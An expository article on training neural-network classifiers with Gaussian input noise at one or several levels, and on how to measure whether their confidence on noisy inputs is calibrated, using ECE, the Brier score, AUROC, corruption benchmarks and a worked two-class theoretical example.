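# Training neural networks on several levels of input noise, and their confidence on noisy inputs

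## Noise levels, confidence and the question at issue

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each of several classes. Training uses labelled examples to set the network's many adjustable numbers, called weights. Since the early 1990s, researchers have often added random noise to those examples during training, at first to stop the network fitting a small data set too closely, and later to keep it accurate on the poor images that real cameras produce. They can use one noise strength throughout training or many. This choice affects how often the network classifies degraded inputs correctly and also the probabilities it returns, which can be inaccurate even when its answers are correct.

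### Adding noise to an input

Most of this work uses additive Gaussian noise. Write the input as a list of numbers x, which for an image are the brightnesses of its pixels. For each number, draw a random value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and add it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The identity matrix I means that the draws for different pixels are independent and have the same spread. The noise level is σ. About two thirds of the draws lie within σ of zero, and about one in twenty lies more than 2σ away.

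Take a strip of four pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), dark at the ends and bright in the middle. Suppose the random draws come out at 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 1.1 standard deviations. The same draws then give very different strips at three noise levels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
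| σ = 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| σ = 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

At σ = 0.1 the bright middle is still clear. At 0.3 the second pixel, originally bright, is darker than the fourth, originally dark. At 1.0 the brightest pixel is one of the originally dark ones, and three of the four values fall outside the range 0 to 1. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) set such values to the nearer of 0 and 1. Because of this common step, called clipping, the noise reaching the network at high σ is no longer exactly Gaussian.

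How much difficulty a given σ creates depends on the scale and size of the data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels stays recognisable at noise levels that make a 56 by 56 copy unrecognisable. So σ = 0.5 does not pose the same difficulty on large photographs as on points in a plane, and results from one do not carry over to the other just because σ is the same.

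Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) note in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that Gaussian noise also occurs outside the laboratory, for instance in low light. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary photographs at five severities. For Gaussian noise, these are σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes these images, Gaussian noise visibly lowers the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text, from the third severity on. SwordBench leaves out the fifth severity because the corruption often hides the object. When the object is hidden, no classifier can be right every time, and its reported probabilities should ideally drop.

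### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where z_c is the logit for class c. Suppose a network that sorts pictures of clothing gives the logits 2, 1 and 0 to coat, shirt and bag. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's prediction is coat, and its confidence, meaning the largest of the class probabilities, is 0.67.

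Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a coat, 1.41 if it shows a shirt, and 2.41 if it shows a bag.

Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction as coat but raises the confidence to 0.87. The loss falls to 0.14 if coat is right and rises to 2.14 if shirt is right. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, whereas confidence depends on how far apart the logits are, so a change in training can affect one without affecting the other. This matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which predictions to discard.

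A common repair, temperature scaling, changes that spread directly by dividing all the logits by one positive number τ before the softmax. A τ above 1 lowers the confidence, and a τ below 1 raises it. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the usual practice, which is to pick the τ that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022) stresses that this τ is a single global value. It corrects a network that is too confident overall, but it stays the same whether a photograph is clean or noisy.

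Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures uncertainty using all the class probabilities, not just the largest. It is 0.83 for the logits 2, 1 and 0, and would reach its maximum of 1.10 if all three classes were equally probable. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct. In a well-calibrated model, about two thirds of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.67 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

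### Training at one level and at several

In single-level training all the added noise has the same σ. At each step the training program takes an example x with its label y, draws a fresh δ, computes the cross-entropy ℓ between the network's output on x + δ and the unchanged label, and adjusts the weights θ to reduce it. Over many steps this minimises

$$L_{\text{single}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

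where 𝔼 stands for an average and f_θ for the network. Mixed-noise training puts one more draw in front. The program first picks σ from some distribution q, then draws δ at that σ:

$$L_{\text{mixed}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The distribution q can cover a short list of σ values or a continuous range. In one setting, Rusak and colleagues pick σ with equal probability from the five ImageNet-C levels. Labels don't change with σ, so an image of a coat at σ = 1.0 is still labeled a coat with probability 1. The network receives only x + δ, so any information about σ has to come from the input itself.

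Published recipes depart from the plain formula. Rusak and colleagues leave half of every batch clean to protect accuracy on clean images, so even their single-level runs involve two conditions, no noise and noise at one σ. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, draw σ uniformly between 0 and a maximum, but they compute the cross-entropy on the clean image only. A second term penalises any difference between the class probabilities for the clean image and those for its noisy copies. Taken literally, that term is lowest when the network's confidence does not react to noise at all.

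### Four things called noise

The word covers several procedures in this literature, and a clean photograph of a coat is enough to separate them.

Input noise changes the photograph but not its label, so the network receives a speckled image of a coat that is still labelled "coat". The formulas above use this kind of noise.

Label noise leaves the photograph unchanged but gives it a wrong label, such as "shirt". It usually comes from mistakes in collecting the data, and Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*, distinguish it from noise that researchers add on purpose. Researchers also alter targets deliberately, for example by label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others. Changing the targets has different effects from adding noise to the inputs. The abstract of *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a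 Generalization Performance* reports a derivation in which weak noise on the network's outputs only adds a constant to the training objective, and so cannot improve performance on new data, while input noise pushes the output towards a smooth function of the input.

Stating an input's uncertainty does not necessarily degrade the input. An instrument may report a measured value with its margin of error, and a two-input network takes the value in one channel and the uncertainty in another. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, built such networks and varied only the stated uncertainty, σ, while feeding the original, undamaged data point into the first channel. Raising σ in that design does not make the picture harder to recognise, which is easy to forget when comparing the results with those from noisy photographs.

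The last kind of noise acts inside the network and leaves the photograph and its label unchanged. Dropout sets a random fraction of the intermediate values to zero at each training step, DropConnect does the same to the weights, and other methods add Gaussian noise to the weights.

### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

A classifier should be unsure about an input in two cases. The first is when the input does not contain enough information to determine its class, which is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. For example, two photographs of the same coat in poor light will differ, and more training examples cannot restore the detail missing from either. The second is when the training examples have not determined the weights well enough for inputs of that kind. This is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more examples of the right kind reduce it.

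Strong noise at a level absent from training can raise both kinds of uncertainty, because it removes detail and makes the input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training set. Mixed-noise training should reduce the uncertainty that comes from unfamiliarity, since heavy noise is then in the training set, but it can't restore the lost detail. A drop in confidence that came only from unfamiliarity could therefore disappear after such training even though the classes remain just as hard to tell apart.

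The softmax output of one network does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Several methods try to capture the model's share by comparing many versions of the network, and three of them appear often in experiments with noise:

- An ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and its output is the average of their probabilities. If one member gives coat 0.9 and another gives shirt 0.9, the average for each class is close to 0.5, so disagreement lowers confidence.
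- Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout switched on after training, runs the same input through the network many times and averages the results. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich used 100 runs on a toy data set and 25 on images.
- Flipout belongs to a family of methods that replace each weight by a normal distribution with a learned centre and width, and draw weights from it at every run. Its own contribution is a cheaper and more stable way to apply those random changes during training.

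Monte Carlo dropout and Flipout approximate a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of values. Ensembles are not built as Bayesian models, but researchers use them for the same purpose.

### How the question arose

Early work added small amounts of noise during training as a regulariser, to reduce overfitting and improve accuracy on ordinary data rather than on noisy inputs. Sietsma and Dow showed experimentally in 1991 that this could improve performance on new examples. In the same year, Koistinen and Holmström (1991), in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise*, treated the noisy copies as artificial extra training data. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, explain that the network never receives exactly the same input twice, so it cannot memorise the training set. Bishop (1995),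 in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed theoretically that, for small σ, the noise acts as a penalty on steep responses to the input.

In the 2010s the aim shifted to robustness, meaning accuracy on damaged inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C as a common test, and distinguished average performance on everyday corruptions from worst-case performance against changes designed to fool the network. Cohen and colleagues worked on the worst case, with much larger noise. Their classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and they could prove that sufficiently small tampering never changes the result. The underlying network has to train on noisy images, because at moderate σ these hardly overlap with clean ones, and a network trained only on clean images cannot be expected to classify them correctly. Accuracy on untampered images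 fell as the noise increased. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

Concern about networks' confidence grew alongside this work. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), by Guo and colleagues, made overconfidence a standard topic and traced it to softmax outputs that put nearly all the probability on one class. Accuracy and calibration need not improve together, and Ferianc and colleagues describe them as often in conflict. They also found that earlier studies of noise injection had mostly looked only at generalisation.

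The first question is whether training on several noise levels helps with levels and kinds of noise left out of training. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis vary σ because they expect a network to memorise a fixed σ and do badly at others, but Rusak and colleagues found that a single well-chosen σ was enough. The second question is whether confidence falls when it should after such training. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich report that when they trained on more levels, the confidence of most of their networks hardly changed as the stated σ rose. Flat confidence is a fault only if accuracy falls, so answering this question requires measuring both together.

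## Measuring calibration when inputs are noisy

Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy takes many predictions. As Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a single prediction is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the prediction is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, however good the model is.

### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

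*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* defines perfect calibration as a conditional probability. With ŷ for the predicted class and p̂ for the confidence,

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share a value, and a finite test set can only give an approximation of this probability. The usual method sorts predictions into intervals of confidence, called bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. Predictions are calibrated in bins on the diagonal and overconfident in bins below it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) gives the two common ways to draw the bins, with equal widths or with equal numbers of predictions. The basic diagram doesn't show how many predictions are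 in each bin, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few images, but Lane's version adds error bars.

These invented results are for 100 photographs at one noise level:

| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 10 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
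| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 34 | 0.85 | +0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) drops the signs and weights each bin by its share of the images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\big|$$

The ECE here is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.085. The calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, is signed and needs no bins. Mean confidence over all 100 images is 0.725 and accuracy is 0.65, so the gap is +0.075. It is slightly smaller than the ECE because the underconfidence in the first bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the others. The ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the gap.

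The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the weighted average of each bin's squared difference, using the same weights. It is 0.088 here, and it penalises large differences more heavily than the ECE does. The maximum calibration error is the largest difference in any bin, 0.10.

All of these measures apply only to the network's top-ranked class. Lane separates this top-label calibration from class-wise calibration, which covers the probability of every class, and from full multiclass calibration, which requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives a medical example where the difference matters. A system reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, and the patient needs the second figure to be right too. Most work on noisy images reports top-label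 results.

### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two older measures, the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, do not use bins. The negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss computed on test data. The Brier score is the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a network classifies a coat with probabilities of 0.665 for coat, 0.245 for shirt and 0.090 for bag, the Brier score is 0.335² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.18. Some authors divide by the number of classes, which gives 0.06 here, so published values are comparable only if they follow the same convention.

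Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, list a drawback of each. The log-likelihood can overemphasise very small probabilities. A correct class given a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, against 0.41 for the coat above. The Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. The log-likelihood can also get worse while accuracy improves. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports a network whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test log-likelihood got worse.

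The Brier score has a useful split. Apply it to the single question of whether the top prediction is correct, and suppose that all predictions in a bin have the same confidence. Then, with ā for overall accuracy,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

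The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. Resolution is large when confidence separates groups of predictions with very different accuracy. For the table of 100 photographs, the terms are 0.008, 0.031 and 0.228, and the score is 0.204.

Splitting the score matters under noise because the total can rise even when a classifier stays perfectly calibrated. A model that is 95% accurate and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.048. At a noise level where it is 55% accurate and always reports 55% confidence, it scores 0.248. The whole increase comes from the uncertainty term.

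### Interval coverage in regression

A regression network predicts a number, so it has no class probability to check. It can report an interval instead. Coverage is the share of test cases whose true value falls inside the interval, and 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the true values. If the network reports a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the 90% interval is μ ± 1.645s.

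Suppose the predicted standard deviation s stays at 1 while input noise raises the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 2. The 90% interval then extends only 0.82 true standard deviations each way, and coverage falls from 90% to 59%. This is the regression counterpart of a classifier whose confidence does not fall as noise increases. Coverage should be reported with interval width, since a network can reach any coverage by making its intervals wide enough.

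Other measures directly compare the predicted spread with the actual error. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) uses the ratio of the root-mean-square error to the root of the mean predicted variance, which would be 2 in this example and 1 for a calibrated network. In their regression test, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich plot the predicted spread against the stated input noise. That plot shows whether the spread changes with the stated noise, but checking whether it changes by the right amount requires comparing it with the errors.

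### A protocol for noise levels

For a classifier, the measurements fit into a short procedure:

1. Fix a grid of σ in advance. It should include zero, the training levels, values between them and values above the largest.
2. At each σ, add fresh noise to the same labelled test images, with the same clipping throughout.
3. Report accuracy, mean confidence, the signed calibration gap and ECE at that σ, with the same binning rule at every level.
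4. Draw accuracy and mean confidence against σ on the same axes. The vertical distance between the two curves is the calibration gap.

Ovadia and colleagues similarly measure accuracy and ECE at each intensity of image corruption. They expect accuracy to fall as the inputs move away from the training data, and hope that uncertainty will rise as accuracy falls, so that calibration stays about the same.

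The confidence curve alone cannot show whether this happens. In the following invented case, two classifiers have identical confidence at every level:

| σ | Mean confidence, both | Accuracy of A | Gap of A | Accuracy of B | Gap of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.88 | +0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.78 | +0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.64 | +0.26 |
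| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | +0.02 | 0.41 | +0.49 |

Classifier A has learned to classify noisy inputs accurately, so its high confidence is justified. Classifier B is wrong more often than right at σ = 0.5, yet its confidence is still 0.90. Falling confidence can also be a fault if accuracy holds steady.

Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich plot confidence and ECE against the stated σ, but not accuracy. Their plots still constrain accuracy, because the gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE. Where confidence is 0.95 and ECE is 0.05, for example, accuracy must be at least 0.90. So a network whose confidence stays high as σ increases can have a low ECE only if it stays accurate. They describe their ECE results as inconclusive, however, which limits how much the bound can tell us. An accuracy curve would have shown directly whether the networks stayed accurate.

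### Averages that hide the fault

Take a classifier that reports 0.75 for every picture. Test it on 1,000 pictures at σ = 0.1, where it gets 950 right, and on 1,000 at σ = 0.5, where it gets 550 right. Pooled, it is correct on 1,500 of 2,000 pictures. That is 75%, exactly the confidence it reported, so the pooled ECE is zero. Level by level, the gap is −0.20 at the low noise level and +0.20 at the high one. The two errors cancel in the pool, and the measure gives a perfect score to a network that is completely insensitive to noise. (The same cancellation can be derived exactly for two Gaussian classes.)

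Lane describes a grouping diagram that could show this. It splits each bin into two groups of inputs, chosen so that their accuracies differ as much as possible, and plots both. For noisy inputs, the noise level σ already defines natural groups, so splitting by σ is simpler.

The classifier that always reports 0.75 also illustrates a more general weakness of ECE. Ovadia and colleagues note that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and that a model can get a perfect ECE by predicting the overall class frequencies for every input. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats. This classifier is calibrated but useless, and because its confidence is the same for every picture, it can't be used to pick out bad pictures to discard.

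The Brier score distinguishes a classifier that always reports 0.75 confidence from one that makes the same predictions but reports 0.95 at low noise and 0.55 at high noise. Measured on the correctness of the top prediction, the first scores 0.188 over the pool and the second scores 0.148. Both have zero calibration error in the pool, and the difference of 0.040 is resolution. This is why *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) plots calibration and sharpness, a term related to resolution, in one diagram. Smoothed calibration plots without sharpness made two recalibration methods much harder to compare.

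### Bias from bins and small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Take 1,000 test images sorted into 15 bins of equal size, with confidence and true accuracy both close to 0.8 in every bin. Each bin holds about 67 images. Its measured accuracy varies by chance around 0.8 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{66.7}} = 0.049$$

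The average absolute size of a normal deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so it is 0.039 here. ECE uses absolute values, so chance deviations above and below don't cancel, and the expected ECE is also 0.039. If the confidences were instead spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, the expected ECE would be 0.036.

This bias depends on accuracy, which is awkward in a study of noise. The same calculation for other values gives the ECE to expect from a perfect model:

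| True accuracy | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 0.80 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.049 | 0.015 |

With 1,000 images per level, then, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model would more than double between a σ with 95% accuracy and one with 50%. The signed gap is worth reporting beside ECE because its chance error averages to zero. At 1,000 images and 80% accuracy, that error has a standard deviation of about 0.013.

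Binning also biases the measurement in the opposite direction. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can only understate the true calibration error, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. For any set of bins, they can construct a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a recalibrated network had a measured error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but its true error was at least twice that. Finer bins hide less of the error, but each contains fewer images, which increases the bias from chance.

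Their remedy for the chance part comes from meteorology. For each bin, it subtracts an estimate of the squared error that chance alone would produce:

$$\widehat{\text{CE}}^2 = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

With the correction, the number of test images needed for a reliable estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to it. In the table of 100 photographs, the squared error is 0.0078 before the correction and −0.0013 after it. The corrected value is negative because the estimated contribution of chance exceeds the measured error, so by this measure 100 images are too few to establish that the model is miscalibrated.

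ECE can also jump after a negligible change in the model. Suppose half of a set of pictures show coats, and a classifier gives every picture a coat probability of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 0.501 to the coats and 0.499 to the rest, the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, because every picture at 0.501 is a coat and no picture at 0.499 is. With ten equal-width bins, the measured ECE jumps too, because a boundary falls at 0.5. With 15 bins it stays at zero, because both values land in the same bin. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) fully describe such discontinuities in *How Flawed Is ECE?*.

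Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) propose a replacement in *Smooth ECE*. Instead of sorting predictions into bins, their measure averages the difference between outcome and probability over neighbouring predictions, with weights from a bell-shaped curve, called a kernel:

$$\text{smECE}_h = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i K_h(t, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i)\right| dt$$

For top-label calibration, p_i is the confidence and y_i is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The bandwidth h controls how far the averaging reaches. A rule ties h to the size of the error, so the user doesn't have to choose it. In the opening example, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and the smoothed value is 0.138 ± 0.016. Small changes in the predictions change the smoothed value only slightly. But the measure still uses absolute values, so chance pushes it above zero in a small sample.

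*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes the smoothing bandwidth at 0.05 to keep results close to those from bins of that width, although this somewhat weakens the guarantees. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) shows a smoothed diagram with a bandwidth of 0.1 next to a binned one, and the two mostly agree. The choice of formula probably matters less than the number of images and whether noise levels are measured separately.

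Lane, whose review covers 82 calibration measures, recommends estimating the uncertainty of whichever one is used and describes two ways to do so. Bootstrapping recomputes the measure on test sets redrawn from the original with replacement. Consistency resampling also draws new labels, using an assumed relation between confidence and accuracy. If that relation is perfect calibration, this gives the ECE that a calibrated model would show on the same confidences, which is the baseline needed at each σ. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, studied how well various quantities, including calibration measures computed on clean training data, predict a drop in accuracy on corrupted images. They found that a favourable average can hide failures under particular training settings, and they advise evaluating such quantities for the corruption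 in question. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeats its analysis of corrupted images with several ECE variants, the log-likelihood and the Brier score, to check that the findings do not depend on one measure.

### Detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs

Calibration depends on the values of the confidences, but discarding the least reliable predictions requires only their order. The usual measure of this ordering is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. If the correct predictions have confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.5, five of the six pairs are in the right order,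 so the AUROC is 0.83. Squaring every confidence would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83.

Pooling noise levels can also make AUROC misleading. A classifier that reports 0.95 for every picture at σ = 0.1 and 0.55 for every picture at σ = 0.5 is calibrated at both levels. Its AUROC is 0.77 over the pool but only 0.5 within each level, because its confidence distinguishes noisier pictures from cleaner ones but not correct predictions from errors at the same noise level. A per-level table should therefore include AUROC too.

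In selective prediction, the user rejects predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold and reports the accuracy of the rest together with the share retained. In the table of 100 photographs, a threshold of 0.6 keeps 70 images at 74% accuracy and a threshold of 0.8 keeps 40 at 85%, compared with 65% for all 100. Ovadia and colleagues plot accuracy against the threshold in this way. In their tests on handwritten digits, one Bayesian method had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but the highest accuracy among confident predictions when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted.

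Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is a different task, in which confidence must separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar inputs belong to none of the known classes, no prediction can be correct and calibration in the ordinary sense is undefined. Ovadia and colleagues therefore report only histograms of confidence and entropy for such data.

Calibration and noise detection can conflict on noisy photographs of known classes. A network that classifies 95% of images correctly at σ = 0.5 should be about 95% confident, but its confidence will then be a poor indicator of the noise. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich write that high confidence after training on more noise levels looks like robustness, yet may stop a network from recognising anomalous data. A user who wants to avoid wrong answers loses nothing as long as accuracy holds, but someone monitoring a camera for faults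 loses a warning signal and would do better to estimate the noise directly.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C as instruments

Much of the image evidence comes from ImageNet-C and the smaller CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C by applying the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. The 15 corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. The noise family has only three members, which are Gaussian noise, shot noise (which comes from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (a colour version of scattered black and white dots). Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 conditions. Some studies add more types; Ovadia and colleagues, for example, use 16 types and 80 conditions.

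The labels stay the same and only the images change, so accuracy and calibration can be compared directly with the clean test set. Severity is a coarser scale than σ because it only orders conditions within one type of corruption, and severity 3 fog need not be as hard as severity 3 Gaussian noise. In *SwordBench*, shot noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy one severity later than Gaussian noise does. Even for Gaussian noise, the five ImageNet-C levels are spaced by a factor of roughly 1.5 and stop at σ = 0.38, so they don't test a network at σ = 0.5 or 1.0. The files are also lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" image includes a little compression damage. Applying a σ grid directly to the clean images avoids these limits but covers only one kind of noise, so the benchmarks are still useful for testing whether a result carries over to others.

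The standard summary score, the mean corruption error, omits information that a noise study needs, because it doesn't show how steeply errors rise with severity or measure confidence. To calculate it, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates at five severities of each type of corruption, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network, and average the ratios over the 15 types. A network with error rates of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80% at the five severities gets the same score as one with 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50%, although the first deteriorates far more steeply.

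Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the corruptions for testing only and discourage training on them. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis use CIFAR-10-C to test networks trained with Gaussian noise, so only the other corruptions are kinds these networks have not seen in training. An earlier version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports that results on 32 by 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones. Findings from CIFAR-10-C therefore need to be checked on ImageNet-C before they are applied to full-sized photographs.

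## Theory of the confidence a network should report

When a network's confidence differs from its accuracy at some noise level σ, whether it could have done better depends on which output minimises the training loss and how much information the input contains about σ. Both can be calculated exactly for a problem with two classes and a single input number. Even in this simple problem, confidence barely changes when σ doubles.

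### What cross-entropy favours

Fix one input x. Let p_c be the true probability of class c given x, and q_c the probability that the network outputs. Averaged over the labels that occur with this x, the cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_c p_c \ln q_c \;=\; -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c \;+\; \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The first term on the right does not involve the network. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best output is the posterior probability p. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule.

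"True" here means true of the data used in training. Mixed-noise training draws a label y, a noise level σ and then the input, so the best output is the posterior under that whole mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(\sigma_k \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, \sigma_k)$$

Intermediate outputs are best, although every label is hard, because the same x can arise from more than one class.

Now let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x = y + σz, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the log-odds of the class +1:

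$$\ln\frac{p(+1\mid x,\sigma)}{p(-1\mid x,\sigma)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2x}{\sigma^2}$$

The best prediction is the sign of x at every noise level, and it is correct with probability Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 0.977 at σ = 0.5 and 0.841 at σ = 1. The right confidence for a given x, however, depends on σ. At x = 0.5, the log-odds are 4 if σ = 0.5 and 1 if σ = 1, so the confidence should be 0.98 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

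### Trained at one level, tested at another

A network trained only at σ = 0.5 learns, at best, log-odds of 8x, and applies this formula at every noise level. At σ = 1 and x = 0.5, it therefore reports a confidence of 0.98, when the correct value is 0.73. Over all inputs at σ = 1, its mean confidence is 0.958 and its accuracy is 0.841, a calibration gap of +0.117.

Doubling the noise lowered mean confidence only from 0.977 to 0.958. Stronger noise pushes some values close to zero, where confidence is low, and others farther from zero, where confidence is even higher, so the two effects nearly cancel.

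A network trained only at σ = 1 makes the opposite mistake, and the error is about as large. It learns log-odds of 2x, so when tested at σ = 0.5, its mean confidence is 0.849 but its accuracy is 0.977.

### Trained on both levels

Suppose half the training examples have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 1, and the network receives only x. Write w(x) for the probability that σ was 0.5 given x. The posterior under the mixture is then

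$$p(+1\mid x) = w(x)\,p(+1\mid x,0.5) + \big(1-w(x)\big)\,p(+1\mid x,1)$$

Since w(x) lies between 0 and 1, the result is a weighted average of the two single-level answers and lies between them. In this example, w(x) is never exactly 0 or 1, and the two answers are equal only at x = 0, so the result lies strictly between them at every other x. With more than two levels, the result lies between the smallest and largest single-level answers for the same reason.

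| x | Right answer if σ = 0.5 | Mixed answer | Right answer if σ = 1 | w(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.720 | 0.622 | 0.38 |
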